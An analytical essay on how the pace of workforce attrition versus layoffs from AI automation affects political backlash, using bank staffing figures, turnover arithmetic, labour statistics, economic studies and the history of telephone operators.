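# How the pace of workforce attrition shapes political backlash against AI automation

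## Attrition, layoffs and backlash: the question and the terms

When a machine becomes able to do a job, an employer can cut the number of people who do it by dismissing some of them or by leaving posts empty as people quit, retire or die. The second route, attrition, is slower, and managers generally expect less trouble from it. It is harder to say whether attrition prevents political opposition to the machine or only delays it, and the answer affects how fast a new technology spreads.

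Large banks were using both layoffs and attrition in 2026. Barclays announced in October that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, as it expanded its use of AI, according to *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026). Bank of America relies mostly on attrition. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that about 1,300 people leave each month and the bank replaces 1,000 of them, which had reduced its staff from about 213,000 to 210,000 since January, according to *Bank of America is only replacing 75% of employees who leave* (Butcher, 2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon has described a similar plan. Retail Banker International reported that 25,000 to 30,000 people leave JPMorgan every year, and Dimon thinks this gives the bank room to retrain people, move them or offer early retirement without large cuts. The overall reductions are still modest. The six largest US banks together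 ended 2025 with 10,600 fewer employees than a year before, out of 1.09 million, according to Banking Dive.

### An office of 100 clerks

Suppose an office employs 100 clerks. Each year ten leave for their own reasons, and the office hires ten replacements. Then new software lets 50 clerks do the work of 100. The clerks employed at that point are the incumbents. The people, mostly young, whom the office would otherwise have hired in the following years are the entrants.

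If the manager dismisses 50 clerks at once, half of the incumbents lose their jobs. Entrants also lose, because an office of 50 with the same turnover hires five people a year instead of ten, which removes 35 openings over seven years. If the manager chooses attrition, no incumbent loses a job. The office stops hiring and a tenth of its remaining staff leave each year, so it gets down to 50 in the seventh year. Over those seven years it offers about two openings instead of 70. Compared with layoffs, attrition in this example saves the jobs of 50 incumbents and roughly doubles the number of openings entrants lose.

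Displacement means the loss of work to automation, whether employers dismiss current workers or new entrants to the labour market go unhired. A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) separates the two in a model labour market that starts with 250 positions. When AI workers were priced at 70% of the human wage, their arrival left 12.2 fewer people in work at the end of the run. With dismissals banned, the loss was 5.0, because AI still took openings that people would have filled. The ban therefore removed a little over half of the loss at that price, but the split depends on the model's settings, and layoffs dominate when AI is cheap.

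Real firms can also grow, which the office example leaves out. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use the AI developer's Claude models, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job to an eliminated position, according to the business adviser Mark Neely (2026) in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. About a third of the hiring reductions came from posts left empty after resignations, which is attrition in the strict sense. Most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. These companies' workforces need not shrink, but entrants still lose openings.

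Anthropic sells the product in question, and its researchers picked companies for variety, as *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) pointed out, so the fractions are weak evidence about the whole economy. The direction does match other evidence. Among managers surveyed in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 31.3% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring and 5.5% expected such hiring to increase. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

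Backlash means organised or electoral opposition that aims to stop, slow or tax a technology, such as a strike over machines or a campaign for a law to restrict them. Private discontent does not count, and neither does worry that people report to pollsters, however widespread. When HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, urged staff not to fight AI, as Daily Sabah reported in *HSBC CEO appeals to staff not to fight AI*, he may have had in mind only individual employees dragging their feet. Faisal describes experts in some of Anthropic's 58 companies doing roughly that. Such resistance can make a project fail inside one firm, but it becomes backlash when those employees organise or vote on the issue.

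Much of the disagreement about whether a backlash against AI exists comes from mixing these up. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, predicted one in February 2026. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* attributed the mood to anxiety and argued that the structural conditions for a populist backlash did not yet exist. In a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action, when AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Discontent can therefore be widespread without much backlash, and the interesting question is what turns discontent into backlash.

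### Why the answer matters for AI

Deployment speed is how quickly workplaces adopt a technology once it works. Opponents can slow deployment in several ways. A legislature can tax automation or require long notice before layoffs. A union can negotiate limits on machines into its contract. A local council can refuse the building permit for a data centre, which leaves less computing power for all AI users.

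Attrition also slows deployment. An employer who waits seven years for clerks to leave must either underuse the software or keep paying people whose work it already does. Waiting may still save money if it prevents a backlash, since a hostile law can cost an industry more than a few years of surplus wages. If waiting only postpones the backlash, employers bear these costs and face the opposition anyway, perhaps after AI has spread to many more occupations and there are more people for the opposition to recruit.

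Governments face a similar gamble, because a quiet labour market gives them little reason to prepare. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, the economist James Feigenbaum describes a 1956 congressional report on automation. By then, American telephone companies had been replacing operators with machines for more than thirty years. Feigenbaum summarises the report's top recommendation as essentially to hope that the economy would grow enough to absorb the workers.

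### Three answers

Forecasts of an AI backlash usually start with job losses, which lead to hardship and then to political opposition. The Council on Foreign Relations has published the argument that even short-term losses would cause enough hardship to generate a backlash. People who think that attrition defuses the backlash, so that opposition never grows large enough to change laws, contracts or the speed of adoption, reject the first step. A layoff happens on a known date to identifiable people who share a grievance. A hiring freeze, as Neely puts it, needs no announcement and leaves "no one to push back". The people who would have been hired are scattered and do not belong to the trade's union, and most of them will not know which job they missed because of AI.

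Automation also seems to hurt entrants less than incumbents. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied American cities before and after dial telephones removed most operator jobs, and found that later cohorts of young women were no less likely to work overall. The harm fell mainly on women who were already operators, who were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. If incumbents suffer most and attrition spares them, then attrition removes most of the grievance. But this depends on entrants finding other jobs. Young women who could no longer become operators went into typing, secretarial work and other jobs, and cohorts who met automation during the Great Depression fared much worse. AI can also do much typing and secretarial work, so it may leave entrants with fewer alternatives than dial telephones did.

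One view is that attrition delays the backlash, so that opposition is weak while the workforce shrinks and becomes effective later. One reason to expect this is that slow losses are hard to see. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, argued in the Washington Examiner's *AI won't cause a sudden job apocalypse, but a war of attrition* (2026) that AI will erode jobs through hiring freezes and attrition, and that the pattern will become obvious only when the openings have gone. Steinhauser compares this to American farming, which fell from about 41% of the workforce to about 2% over the twentieth century, showing that a slow decline can be enormous. But the article is about jobs rather than political opposition, and people who recognise a loss late may not organise against it.

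Better support comes from signs that people do notice what happens to those trying to enter the workforce. In a poll that Gizmodo reported, nearly four in five people said they were concerned about young people finding fewer job opportunities because of AI. Both young people and their parents vote. Attrition may also slow before employers have cut as many jobs as they want to. Most people who quit do so for another job, so if every employer freezes hiring, few can leave. The consultancy Distribution Strategy Group suggests in *The AI Attrition Myth* that turnover of 15% to 20% a year could then fall to low single digits. This is more an argument than a finding, but the mechanism is plausible, and an employer in that position would have to choose between layoffs and cutting jobs much more slowly.

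Workers who keep their jobs may still become discontented. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reviews research on why workers whom technology has hurt move towards populist parties even where the state compensates them. One prominent explanation is lost status. A clerk in an office that no longer hires clerks still has a salary, but may reasonably conclude that the occupation has no future. In Jacobs's own survey of 8,234 adults in four countries, a fifth of workers would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their pay. These findings are a problem for compensated attrition, in which employers pay to reduce the workforce gradually through job guarantees, buyouts, early pensions or guaranteed income.

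It is also possible that backlash depends mainly on things other than the pace of job loss. One may be how well workers are organised, since a union that can close a port has power that a thousand separate clerks lack. Another may be prices. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed changes in jobs against changes in prices, on the premise that voters are consumers as well as workers. Beliefs about AI's effects may matter too. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues, from a survey of 6,056 people in the same two countries, that whether parties take up AI as an issue will depend on whom the public believes it helps and harms. People can also oppose AI for reasons unrelated to their jobs. The photograph that *Time* ran with Lissner's essay shows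 the "March for Water and a Sustainable Future", a protest against a data centre in San Marcos.

Standard Chartered, a London bank with most of its business in Asia, shows how much beliefs and wording might matter. In May 2026 its chief executive, Bill Winters, said that AI would replace "lower-value human capital" in some cases. A former president of Singapore called the remark disturbing, Hong Kong's banking regulator questioned the bank, and Winters apologised. The bank's plan that month was to cut about 8,000 back-office jobs by 2030, which is at most about 2,200 a year and no faster than the earlier pace of about 2,300. *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that Winters said in November that automation had removed about 25,000 posts over 11 years, while other jobs took their place and the total stayed at about 100,000. The comparison is rough because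 those new jobs offset the earlier losses. It is also hard to say whether people objected to the phrase or the plan, because both became public in the same month.

### Three occupations, and how much they can settle

Three American occupations have already gone through automation from start to finish. One was telephone operator, a job that involved connecting calls by hand. In the 1920s it employed hundreds of thousands of workers and was one of the most common entry-level jobs for young women. AT&T, which dominated the industry, began replacing operators with mechanical switches around 1920 and took about half a century to finish, though dial service covered more than 60% of its network by 1940, according to Broadstreet.

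Around 1950, tens of thousands of people still worked as elevator operators in office towers, department stores and apartment houses. Over the next few decades, most buildings switched to elevators that passengers operate themselves.

Dockworkers used to move cargo on and off ships piece by piece. In 1956 the container ship *Ideal X* sailed from Newark to Houston, and over the next two decades containers took over much of the trade at ports that had employed tens of thousands of dockworkers.

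The three cases differ in many ways at once. Most telephone operators were young women, many of whom would leave within a few years, and one company controlled most of their jobs. Elevator operators worked for many separate landlords. Dockworkers were men with long careers and strong unions, and their strikes could hold up a region's trade. If dockworkers got better terms than operators did, the reason could be the pace of the change, the union, the length of the careers or the position of the port, and three cases are too few to tell which. The sample is also biased because the cases are well known, and historians tend to study occupations that vanished or whose workers fought back. A trade that shrank by a third over thirty years with little protest leaves less of a record, but it would support the view that attrition defuses the backlash.

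A few cases can still refute a general rule, since a single occupation that lost its work abruptly without much protest would show that sudden displacement does not always cause a backlash. Cases can also show the order of events, such as whether a union objected before the machines arrived or years afterwards. Comparisons within one occupation are stronger evidence. Feigenbaum and Gross could compare many cities that switched to dial telephone service at different dates, which holds the job and largely the employer constant. But they measured employment, and Feigenbaum describes his remarks on the politics as more speculative.

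While a workforce is shrinking, even a large number of cases cannot show whether attrition has defused a backlash or only delayed it, because there is little opposition either way. The difference appears only in later years, which have passed for the telephone operators but not for workers whose employers began leaving posts empty because of AI in 2025 or 2026.

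## How fast an occupation can shrink without dismissals

An employer can avoid layoffs only if people leave at least as fast as it wants to cut jobs. Ordinary departures halved the imaginary office of 100 clerks in seven years, but an employer may want to cut jobs much faster, and departure rates vary widely between occupations.

### The arithmetic

Let s be the natural leaving rate, the share of staff who quit, retire or die in a year. An employer with N workers who stops hiring has N(1−s) left after one year, N(1−s)² after two, and after T years

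N(1−s)^T

If the employer wants to have cut a share c of the jobs by then, it needs only N(1−c) people. When more than that remain, it has to dismiss the surplus:

dismissals = N × max(0, (1−s)^T − (1−c))

The "max" simply sets dismissals at zero when departures alone have reached the target.

Suppose an employer wants to cut 80% of its jobs in three years. If 40% of the staff leave each year, 21.6% of the original workforce remains at the end, so the employer dismisses about 2% to reach its target of 20%. If 10% leave each year, 72.9% remains and the employer dismisses 53%. The table shows dismissals as a share of the original workforce for other leaving rates.

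| Natural leaving rate | Years to halve | Years to fall by 80% | Dismissals, 80% cut in 3 years | Dismissals, 80% cut in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 31.4 | 66% | 40% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 15.3 | 53% | 15% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 7.2 | 31% | none |
| 40% | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2% | none |

AT&T's telephone operators had turnover of about 40% a year, close to the bottom row of the table. The timetable matters as much as the leaving rate. If 10% of an employer's staff leave each year, cutting the workforce by 80% in three years means dismissing more than half of the original staff, while making the same cut over ten years means dismissing only 15%. This difference is the basic argument for laws that phase automation in.

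Rearranging the formula shows that an employer needs an annual leaving rate of at least 1 − (1−c)^(1/T) to cut a share c of its jobs in T years without dismissals. An 80% cut in three years requires a rate of 41.5%. A 25% cut in five years requires only 5.6%, which most employers could manage.

Few employers stop hiring altogether. If an employer replaces a share r of the people who leave, s in the formula becomes s(1−r). For example, Bank of America loses about 7% of its staff a year and is replacing about three-quarters of the people who leave. A complete hiring freeze would halve its staff in roughly nine years, but at the current rate of replacement, halving would take about forty years.

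The formula can also be used to calculate the cost of waiting for workers to leave. The clerks' office needs only 50 people from the first day, but it employs 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. Until it gets down to 50, it pays for about 172 surplus clerk-years, or 3.4 years of wages for each job it cuts. An employer could offer each of 50 clerks up to that much to leave at once and be no worse off. If 40% of the clerks left each year, the surplus would be only 1.2 years of wages per job. Compensated attrition therefore makes most sense for employers whose workers rarely leave.

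### How often people leave

American employers recorded 3.3 million quits in October 2026, or 2.1% of all jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). Layoffs and discharges came to 1.6 million, or 1.0%. Another 334,000 separations were due to retirement, death, disability or transfer within the same firm.

Quits therefore matter far more to attrition than retirements do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026) reports 38.0 million quits in 2025 and 3.5 million separations in the category that includes retirement. If employers lost staff only through that category, they would lose about 2% a year, and a hiring freeze would take around thirty years to halve a workforce. An ageing workforce may therefore not solve the problem. Retirements mostly continue when other employers stop hiring,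 but they are too few to make up for the drop in quits.

A hiring freeze would shrink the average American employer more slowly than the 2025 separation rates suggest. Twelve months of quits and other separations at those rates add up to about 26% of jobs, well above the 20% row of the table, but that total can count the same post more than once. If a new waiter quits after three months and the replacement does the same, the survey records two quits from one post. Under a freeze, the first waiter would not be replaced, so the second quit would not happen.

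Tenure, the time people have spent with their employer, gives a better estimate. If a workforce's size and its pattern of hiring and leaving stay constant, the time people have served has the same distribution as the time they have left to serve. The median tenure is therefore also the time it would take for half of the current staff to leave if hiring stopped. In 2024, median tenure was 5.7 years in management occupations and 2 years in food preparation and serving, according to *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years*. Without layoffs, halving the staff would take longer than these figures suggest, because layoffs also shorten tenure.

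The turnover survey's breakdown by industry shows a similar pattern, although it also mixes layoffs with voluntary departures. In January 2026, 6.1% of jobs in hotels and restaurants ended, compared with 2.3% in manufacturing, 1.9% in finance and insurance, and 1.4% in state and local government. A restaurant chain that automated its kitchens could probably wait for its cooks to leave, but a city government or an insurer that wanted to move as quickly would have to dismiss people.

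These are departures from an employer, but an occupation shrinks only when people leave that line of work, which happens much less often. A nurse who moves to another hospital leaves a vacancy but is still a nurse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* compares 66.1 million separations from jobs in 2018 with an estimated 18.9 million separations from occupations a year. The agency counts people as having left an occupation only if they stay out of the labour force for at least four months or move to a different major group of occupations, so a clerk who switches to another kind of office job does not count. Even allowing for that strict definition, attrition probably shrinks a whole occupation much more slowly than it can shrink a single firm.

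The agency's projections can be used to estimate the rate at which people leave a particular occupation. In these projections, openings equal separations plus the net change in employment (Wolf and Lockard 2018, *Occupational separations*). In a shrinking occupation the net change is negative, so some of the people who leave are not replaced. Wagedex's *Customer Service Representatives* reproduces the agency's projections for customer service representatives, one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment was 2,814,000 in 2024 and is projected to fall 5.5% over the decade, with 341,700 openings a year. The fall is about 15,500 jobs a year, so the projections imply that about 357,000 people leave the occupation annually, or roughly 13% of its workforce.

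At an annual attrition rate of 13%, a nationwide hiring freeze would halve the occupation in about five years. An 80% cut in three years would still require employers to dismiss 46% of the original workforce. The occupation has actually shrunk far more slowly, losing about 130,000 jobs, or 4.8% of the total, between May 2024 and May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. In principle, employers could have made that cut without dismissals by leaving fewer than two in five vacated jobs unfilled. The 13% figure is rough because it excludes moves to similar office jobs and includes some people who left because they were dismissed.

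Official forecasts suggest that employers could also make nearly all the expected job cuts in other occupations without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026) expects the US economy to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. Over the same period, it expects employment to fall by 34% for typists, nearly 28% for telephone operators and 26% for data entry keyers, according to TechInformed. That is about 4% a year for typists and 3% for the other two. The agency says that in most declining occupations, the number of people expected to leave exceeds the expected fall in employment, so there will still be openings. But these forecasts cover ten years, and AI may be able to do the work well before 2035.

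Estimates of attrition depend heavily on how departures are counted. Until 2015 the agency estimated replacement needs by comparing the size of each age group in an occupation at two dates five years apart. This captures workers who enter an occupation young and retire from it old, but Wolf and Lockard explain that it missed people who left in mid-career when others of the same age joined. The method implied that the average occupation had to replace only 23.5% of its workers in ten years, and that a typical worker would spend about 42 years in the same occupation. An employer or ministry relying on those estimates would conclude that attrition was far too slow to be useful. Counting the people who change careers makes it look much more practical.

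### Why departures slow down

The formula assumes that s stays the same for as long as the freeze lasts. There are good reasons to think it would fall.

Distribution Strategy Group warns that turnover could collapse if every employer froze hiring at once. With turnover of 18% a year, a hiring freeze halves the workforce in three and a half years, but at 3% it takes nearly 23.

The national figures for 2025 show a mild version of this. Quits fell by 1.3 million from the year before, while layoffs and discharges rose by 1.2 million. Total separations hardly changed, but fewer of them were voluntary. In the year to October 2026, by contrast, monthly quits rose by 320,000 and layoffs fell by 324,000, which makes attrition somewhat easier. Both changes are small compared with the more than three million quits a month, and they are weak evidence of what would happen if employers froze hiring in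 a large group of occupations at once.

Some employers could also cut unfilled vacancies before they needed anyone to leave. Economists at Goldman Sachs found that this had softened the effects of automation over the previous four years, because much of the automation was in occupations that were short of candidates. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that this protection was mostly gone by May 2026 and that the next stage would be harder on workers.

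The second difficulty is that some workers are more likely to leave than others. Imagine 100 workers, half of whom have a 25% chance of leaving in any year and half a 5% chance. In the first year 15 leave. Because the workers more likely to leave tend to go sooner, the remaining staff are increasingly people who seldom leave. After five years 51 remain, compared with 44 if 15% had left every year. After ten years 33 remain instead of 20, and fewer than 7% of them are now leaving each year. The employer would need about 18 years to cut 80% of the jobs, instead of the ten it would take at a constant 15%.

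Real workforces appear to behave much like this. The median American employee had been with their employer for 4.2 years in 2016. With that median, only about a fifth of employees would have had ten or more years of tenure if everyone were equally likely to leave. The actual share was about a third in January 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *About one-third of wage and salary workers had 10 or more years* (2022). Among workers aged 16 to 19, 78.5% had been in their job for a year or less, compared with 11.2% of those aged 65 and over.

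The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists age, sex, education and type of occupation as the characteristics that most affect whether a worker leaves. Older workers are more likely to retire but less likely to switch occupations, since they usually have more pay and seniority to lose. Occupations with many older workers therefore do not consistently have the highest leaving rates. After several years of a hiring freeze, an employer's workforce is older and more attached to the job than when the freeze began. If the employer later resorts to layoffs, it will be dismissing people who have worked there for ten or twenty years.

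The people who leave are also not always the people whose work has disappeared. Suppose an office has 60 clerks, 5% of whom leave each year, and 40 advisers, 20% of whom leave, and new software does much of the clerks' work. Eleven people leave in the first year, but eight of them are advisers whom the office still needs. Unless some clerks can become advisers, the office has to hire eight people while paying clerks who have little to do. The leaving rate is 11% for the whole office but only 5% for the jobs it wants to cut. Managers who say that normal turnover gives them room to automate are usually quoting the company-wide rate, and whether that is the right one depends on how easily they can retrain people.

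### Whether shrinking occupations lose people through fewer hires or more departures

Economists have studied how occupations shrink by following individual workers in and out of jobs that machines were taking over. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) classed American sales, office, construction, production and transport jobs as routine, meaning that their tasks follow well-defined procedures. The share of people aged 16 to 75 who held such jobs fell by a quarter, from a peak of 36.1% to 27.0% at the end of 2012.

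Their data came from the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households in consecutive months. For each month from 1976 to 2012, they calculated how likely people were to move between employment in four types of occupation, unemployment and being outside the labour force. They then recalculated employment with one set of those probabilities held at its level before the decline and the others changing as they really did. If routine employment fell by less in this calculation, the change in that set of probabilities accounts for part of the decline.

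| Probability held at its earlier level | Share of decline avoided by early 2007 | Share of decline avoided by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from unemployment into a routine job | 17% | 37% |
| Moving from outside the labour force into a routine job | 5% | 29% |
| Leaving a routine job and the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All of these together | 34% | 64% |

Changes in the rate at which people moved from routine jobs into unemployment had essentially no effect on the decline in those jobs. At first sight, this strongly supports the idea that routine jobs disappeared by attrition, with employers hiring fewer people. Changes in the behaviour and prospects of the young were especially important. The ageing and better education of the population explained at most 30% of the decline in manual routine jobs and less than 10% of the decline in clerical and sales jobs.

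Employers still laid people off at the usual rate, but those people became less likely to be hired again. About half of the effect of lower hiring from unemployment came from a fall in the rate at which former routine workers returned to routine jobs. In an average month in the late 1970s, 23.1% of unemployed manual routine workers returned to that kind of work, compared with 13.9% after the middle of 2009. These workers experienced the decline as a layoff followed by a long search, although it appears in employers' records as unfilled posts. An occupation can therefore shrink entirely through lower hiring and still leave many people with a grievance.

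The study only partly settles the question. The three sets of probabilities leave about a third of the decline unexplained. Cortes and colleagues left direct moves between types of job, an important form of attrition, out of this part of their analysis because the survey recorded them badly before 1994. Much of the effect appears after 2009, when unemployed people's chances of finding work of every kind fell, though they fell much more for routine jobs.

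In a later paper, *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found that the groups most affected by the decline in routine jobs also account for a substantial part of the rise in the number of people without work and in low-wage manual jobs. In their model, automation alone explains relatively little of these changes.

The effects of automation are easier to test in German factories, because the machines are easier to identify. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used social security records to follow workers in 402 local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. They estimated the number of robots in each market from the number each industry installed nationally and the local mix of industries. To separate the effect of the technology from purely German trends, they used robot adoption in other rich countries.

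Total employment did not fall in the areas with more robots. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but growth in services, mostly business services, offset the loss. Dauth and colleagues found that for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, manufacturing employment grew 0.47 percentage points less over the twenty years. Young people who had not yet started work in 1994 accounted for 0.25 points of this, or just over half. Including people who would otherwise have come from other sectors, other regions or unemployment, non-incumbents accounted for 83%.

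Robots made incumbents more likely to still be at the same plant in 2014 and less likely to be at a different manufacturing plant, as one would expect if plants were keeping their own staff and hiring fewer people from elsewhere. Most affected workers who stayed moved to new occupations within the plant, generally with better pay and less routine work. The office in the example above would need to retrain its staff in the same way. Workers who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover it.

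The effect on staying at the same plant was twice as large where unions were stronger. Dauth and colleagues suggest that this reflects the cost of dismissing people and the influence of works councils, the elected bodies through which German employees take part in company decisions. They do not treat this as proof that unions caused the difference, since strongly unionised regions may differ in other ways. The estimated loss for young entrants was also smaller in the unionised regions (0.13 points against 0.42), even though strong protection for incumbents might be expected to leave less for newcomers. These estimates are imprecise, so the gap may be partly chance.

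The German entrants did not obviously do badly. More of them went to university instead of into apprenticeships, and many started work in the growing service sector. Dauth and colleagues think the long-run effect on their welfare may even have been positive.

Robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany, which is about as close as the evidence comes to showing attrition working as its supporters hope. But the change was very slow. Over twenty years, an area with many robots (at the 75th percentile) lost only about 1.4% more of its manufacturing jobs than one with few (at the 25th). Almost any attrition rate could absorb a loss that small, so the German case is weak evidence of what employers there would have done if they had wanted to cut a third of their workers in five years.

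In a note of 22 October 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs examined much faster declines in 25 occupations where technology had greatly reduced the need for labour. They include photo processors, proofreaders, file clerks, travel agents, bank tellers, telephone operators and dockworkers. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25% in the five years after the technology arrived, and by nearly 60% among photo processors, according to 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

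Unlike the study of routine jobs, the note attributes most of the fall to departures. The annual separation rate rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In 17 occupations, higher separations contributed more to the decline than lower hiring. Goldman concludes that investors should watch AI-related layoffs for early signs of displacement, because hiring plans may change too slowly.

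The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Separations include quits as well as dismissals, so a higher separation rate could mean that employers dismissed more people, or that more workers quit because they saw no future in the trade. If the increase was mainly quits, automation sped up attrition just when employers needed it, which would partly offset the slowdown that comes from the most mobile workers leaving first. If it was mainly dismissals, attrition was too slow or employers did not try it. The difference is crucial for understanding backlash, but the averages don't show which explanation is right.

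By the formula, employment can fall 25% in five years without dismissals if 5.6% of workers leave each year, well below the 13% or so for customer service representatives. The average employer in the sample could therefore probably have made the whole cut by not replacing people who left, yet hiring rates barely moved. A 60% fall in the number of photo processors over five years would need a leaving rate of nearly 17%, and some shops must have closed outright, which a hiring freeze cannot soften.

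The results of the two American studies may also differ less than they seem to. Cortes and colleagues used very broad groups, so a typist who became a payroll clerk stayed within routine work and did not count as a departure. In a study of 25 narrow occupations, the same move counts as a separation. Goldman chose occupations that technology hit especially hard, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. Goldman is also a bank writing for investors, and its note has not had the kind of review that the academic studies have.

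### Recessions

Attrition is easiest to plan in a steady economy, but employers have tended to cut automatable jobs during recessions. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all of the employment loss in routine occupations over the previous 35 years happened during economic downturns. A chart in the Goldman note shows a similar pattern, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

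This can be reconciled with Cortes and colleagues, who concluded that what happened during recessions mattered little for the long-run decline because recessions are short. Jaimovich and Siu co-wrote both papers. In the past, employers laid off routine workers in a recession and hired again in the recovery. From the 1980s for manual work, and the 1990s for clerical and sales work, the layoffs continued but employers no longer hired enough people afterwards to reverse them. The number of jobs drops during the recession, and low hiring in the following years makes the drop permanent.

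Workers experience this as much less gradual than the flow figures suggest. Someone in a routine job could see no sign of trouble during several years of growth, then lose the job in the same few months as many others in the same trade. A study that averages over 36 years will record lower hiring, even though these workers will remember a layoff.

In a recession, companies have less revenue to pay surplus staff and can attribute layoffs to something other than machines. Two other Goldman economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, whom Lichtenberg quotes, cite the view that firms use recessions to restructure by laying off workers in less productive areas. Briggs found that the 25 occupations lost an extra 4% of their employment over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. In a comparison of industries, each 1% technology-driven gain in productivity ordinarily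 raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points when the overall jobless rate was already rising.

Natural attrition is also at its lowest during recessions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the quit rate as a measure of workers' willingness or ability to leave their jobs, and both fall when few employers are hiring. An employer that planned to shrink by attrition then needs to cut jobs faster in the same year that fewer workers are leaving.

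Suppose a company employs 100 customer service staff, 13% of whom leave each year, and plans to shrink to 50 in five years without dismissing anyone. After two years it has 76 and is on schedule. Then a recession begins and the leaving rate drops to 6%. If the company keeps to its policy, it still has 63 people at the end of the fifth year, 13 more than planned. If falling revenue instead forces it to cut to 50 immediately, it has to dismiss 26 people, about a third of those who remain.

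AI may make this more likely. Only 23% of American establishments were using AI in some of their regular work when Goldman wrote its note, so most of the reduction in jobs that it expects is still to come. Briggs estimates that if AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, up to 9% of workers will be displaced during the transition, and slower hiring will reduce employment by another 3%. Both figures are historical averages for a 1% gain multiplied by fifteen, which assumes that the effects grow in proportion to the gain. If the 9% were spread evenly over a decade, less than 1% of workers would be displaced each year, far fewer than ordinarily quit or retire. But nothing ensures an even spread, since employers may concentrate the cuts in a few occupations, and Briggs expects the timing to follow the business cycle.

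An employer that relies on attrition while its software improves may unintentionally build up a larger surplus of staff each year, particularly if only the workers who rarely leave are still there. A recession gives it a reason to dismiss the surplus all at once. The people it dismisses are then the ones who stayed longest, and they have to look for work when few employers in their occupation are hiring. Even without a recession between 2023 and 2025, many workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years, because their employer closed, moved or no longer needed them, didn't find another quickly. Only about two-thirds were employed in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), while 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force.

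## Telephone operators: high turnover, overnight replacement, little protest

Up to 40% of telephone operators left each year, according to AT&T's internal memos, enough for attrition to absorb nearly all of an 80% cut made over three years. Dial telephones removed most of the operators' work on local calls, and the women organised little opposition. But many of those who held the job when the machines arrived were left worse off by the change, so turnover alone cannot explain the weak protest.

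### The switchboard and the dial

Telephone operators connected callers by plugging wires into jacks on a switchboard. They worked in exchanges, each of which joined the lines of up to 10,000 nearby subscribers. The work grew faster than the network because each new subscriber could be connected to all the existing ones, so the hundredth added 99 possible connections and the ten-thousandth added 9,999. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its staff were operators.

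The company wanted young women who had finished high school, lived with their families and had good eyesight, a pleasing voice and a calm temper. It hired no Black operators until after 1940. The pace was exhausting, but the job paid better than factory work, and former operators described it as desirable. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Far more held the job at some point, because a company that keeps 100 operators and loses 40% a year has to hire 400 women in a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7% of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some time between 1910 and 1940.

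Dial telephones let callers connect calls without an operator. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved mechanical selectors at the exchange until the circuit was complete. AT&T's engineers expected the equipment to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. Long-distance calls, information requests and emergencies still needed operators, mostly experienced ones.

Dial telephones spread slowly across the country. An inventor had devised mechanical switching by 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service covered 32% of the company's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, closed in June 1978.

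The change was abrupt in any one city. The local company first spent two or three years getting regulators' approval, installing equipment, handing out dial telephones and printing new directories. Then, in what the industry called a cutover, engineers cut the wires to the switchboards and connected them to the machines. This took a few minutes and usually happened at night.

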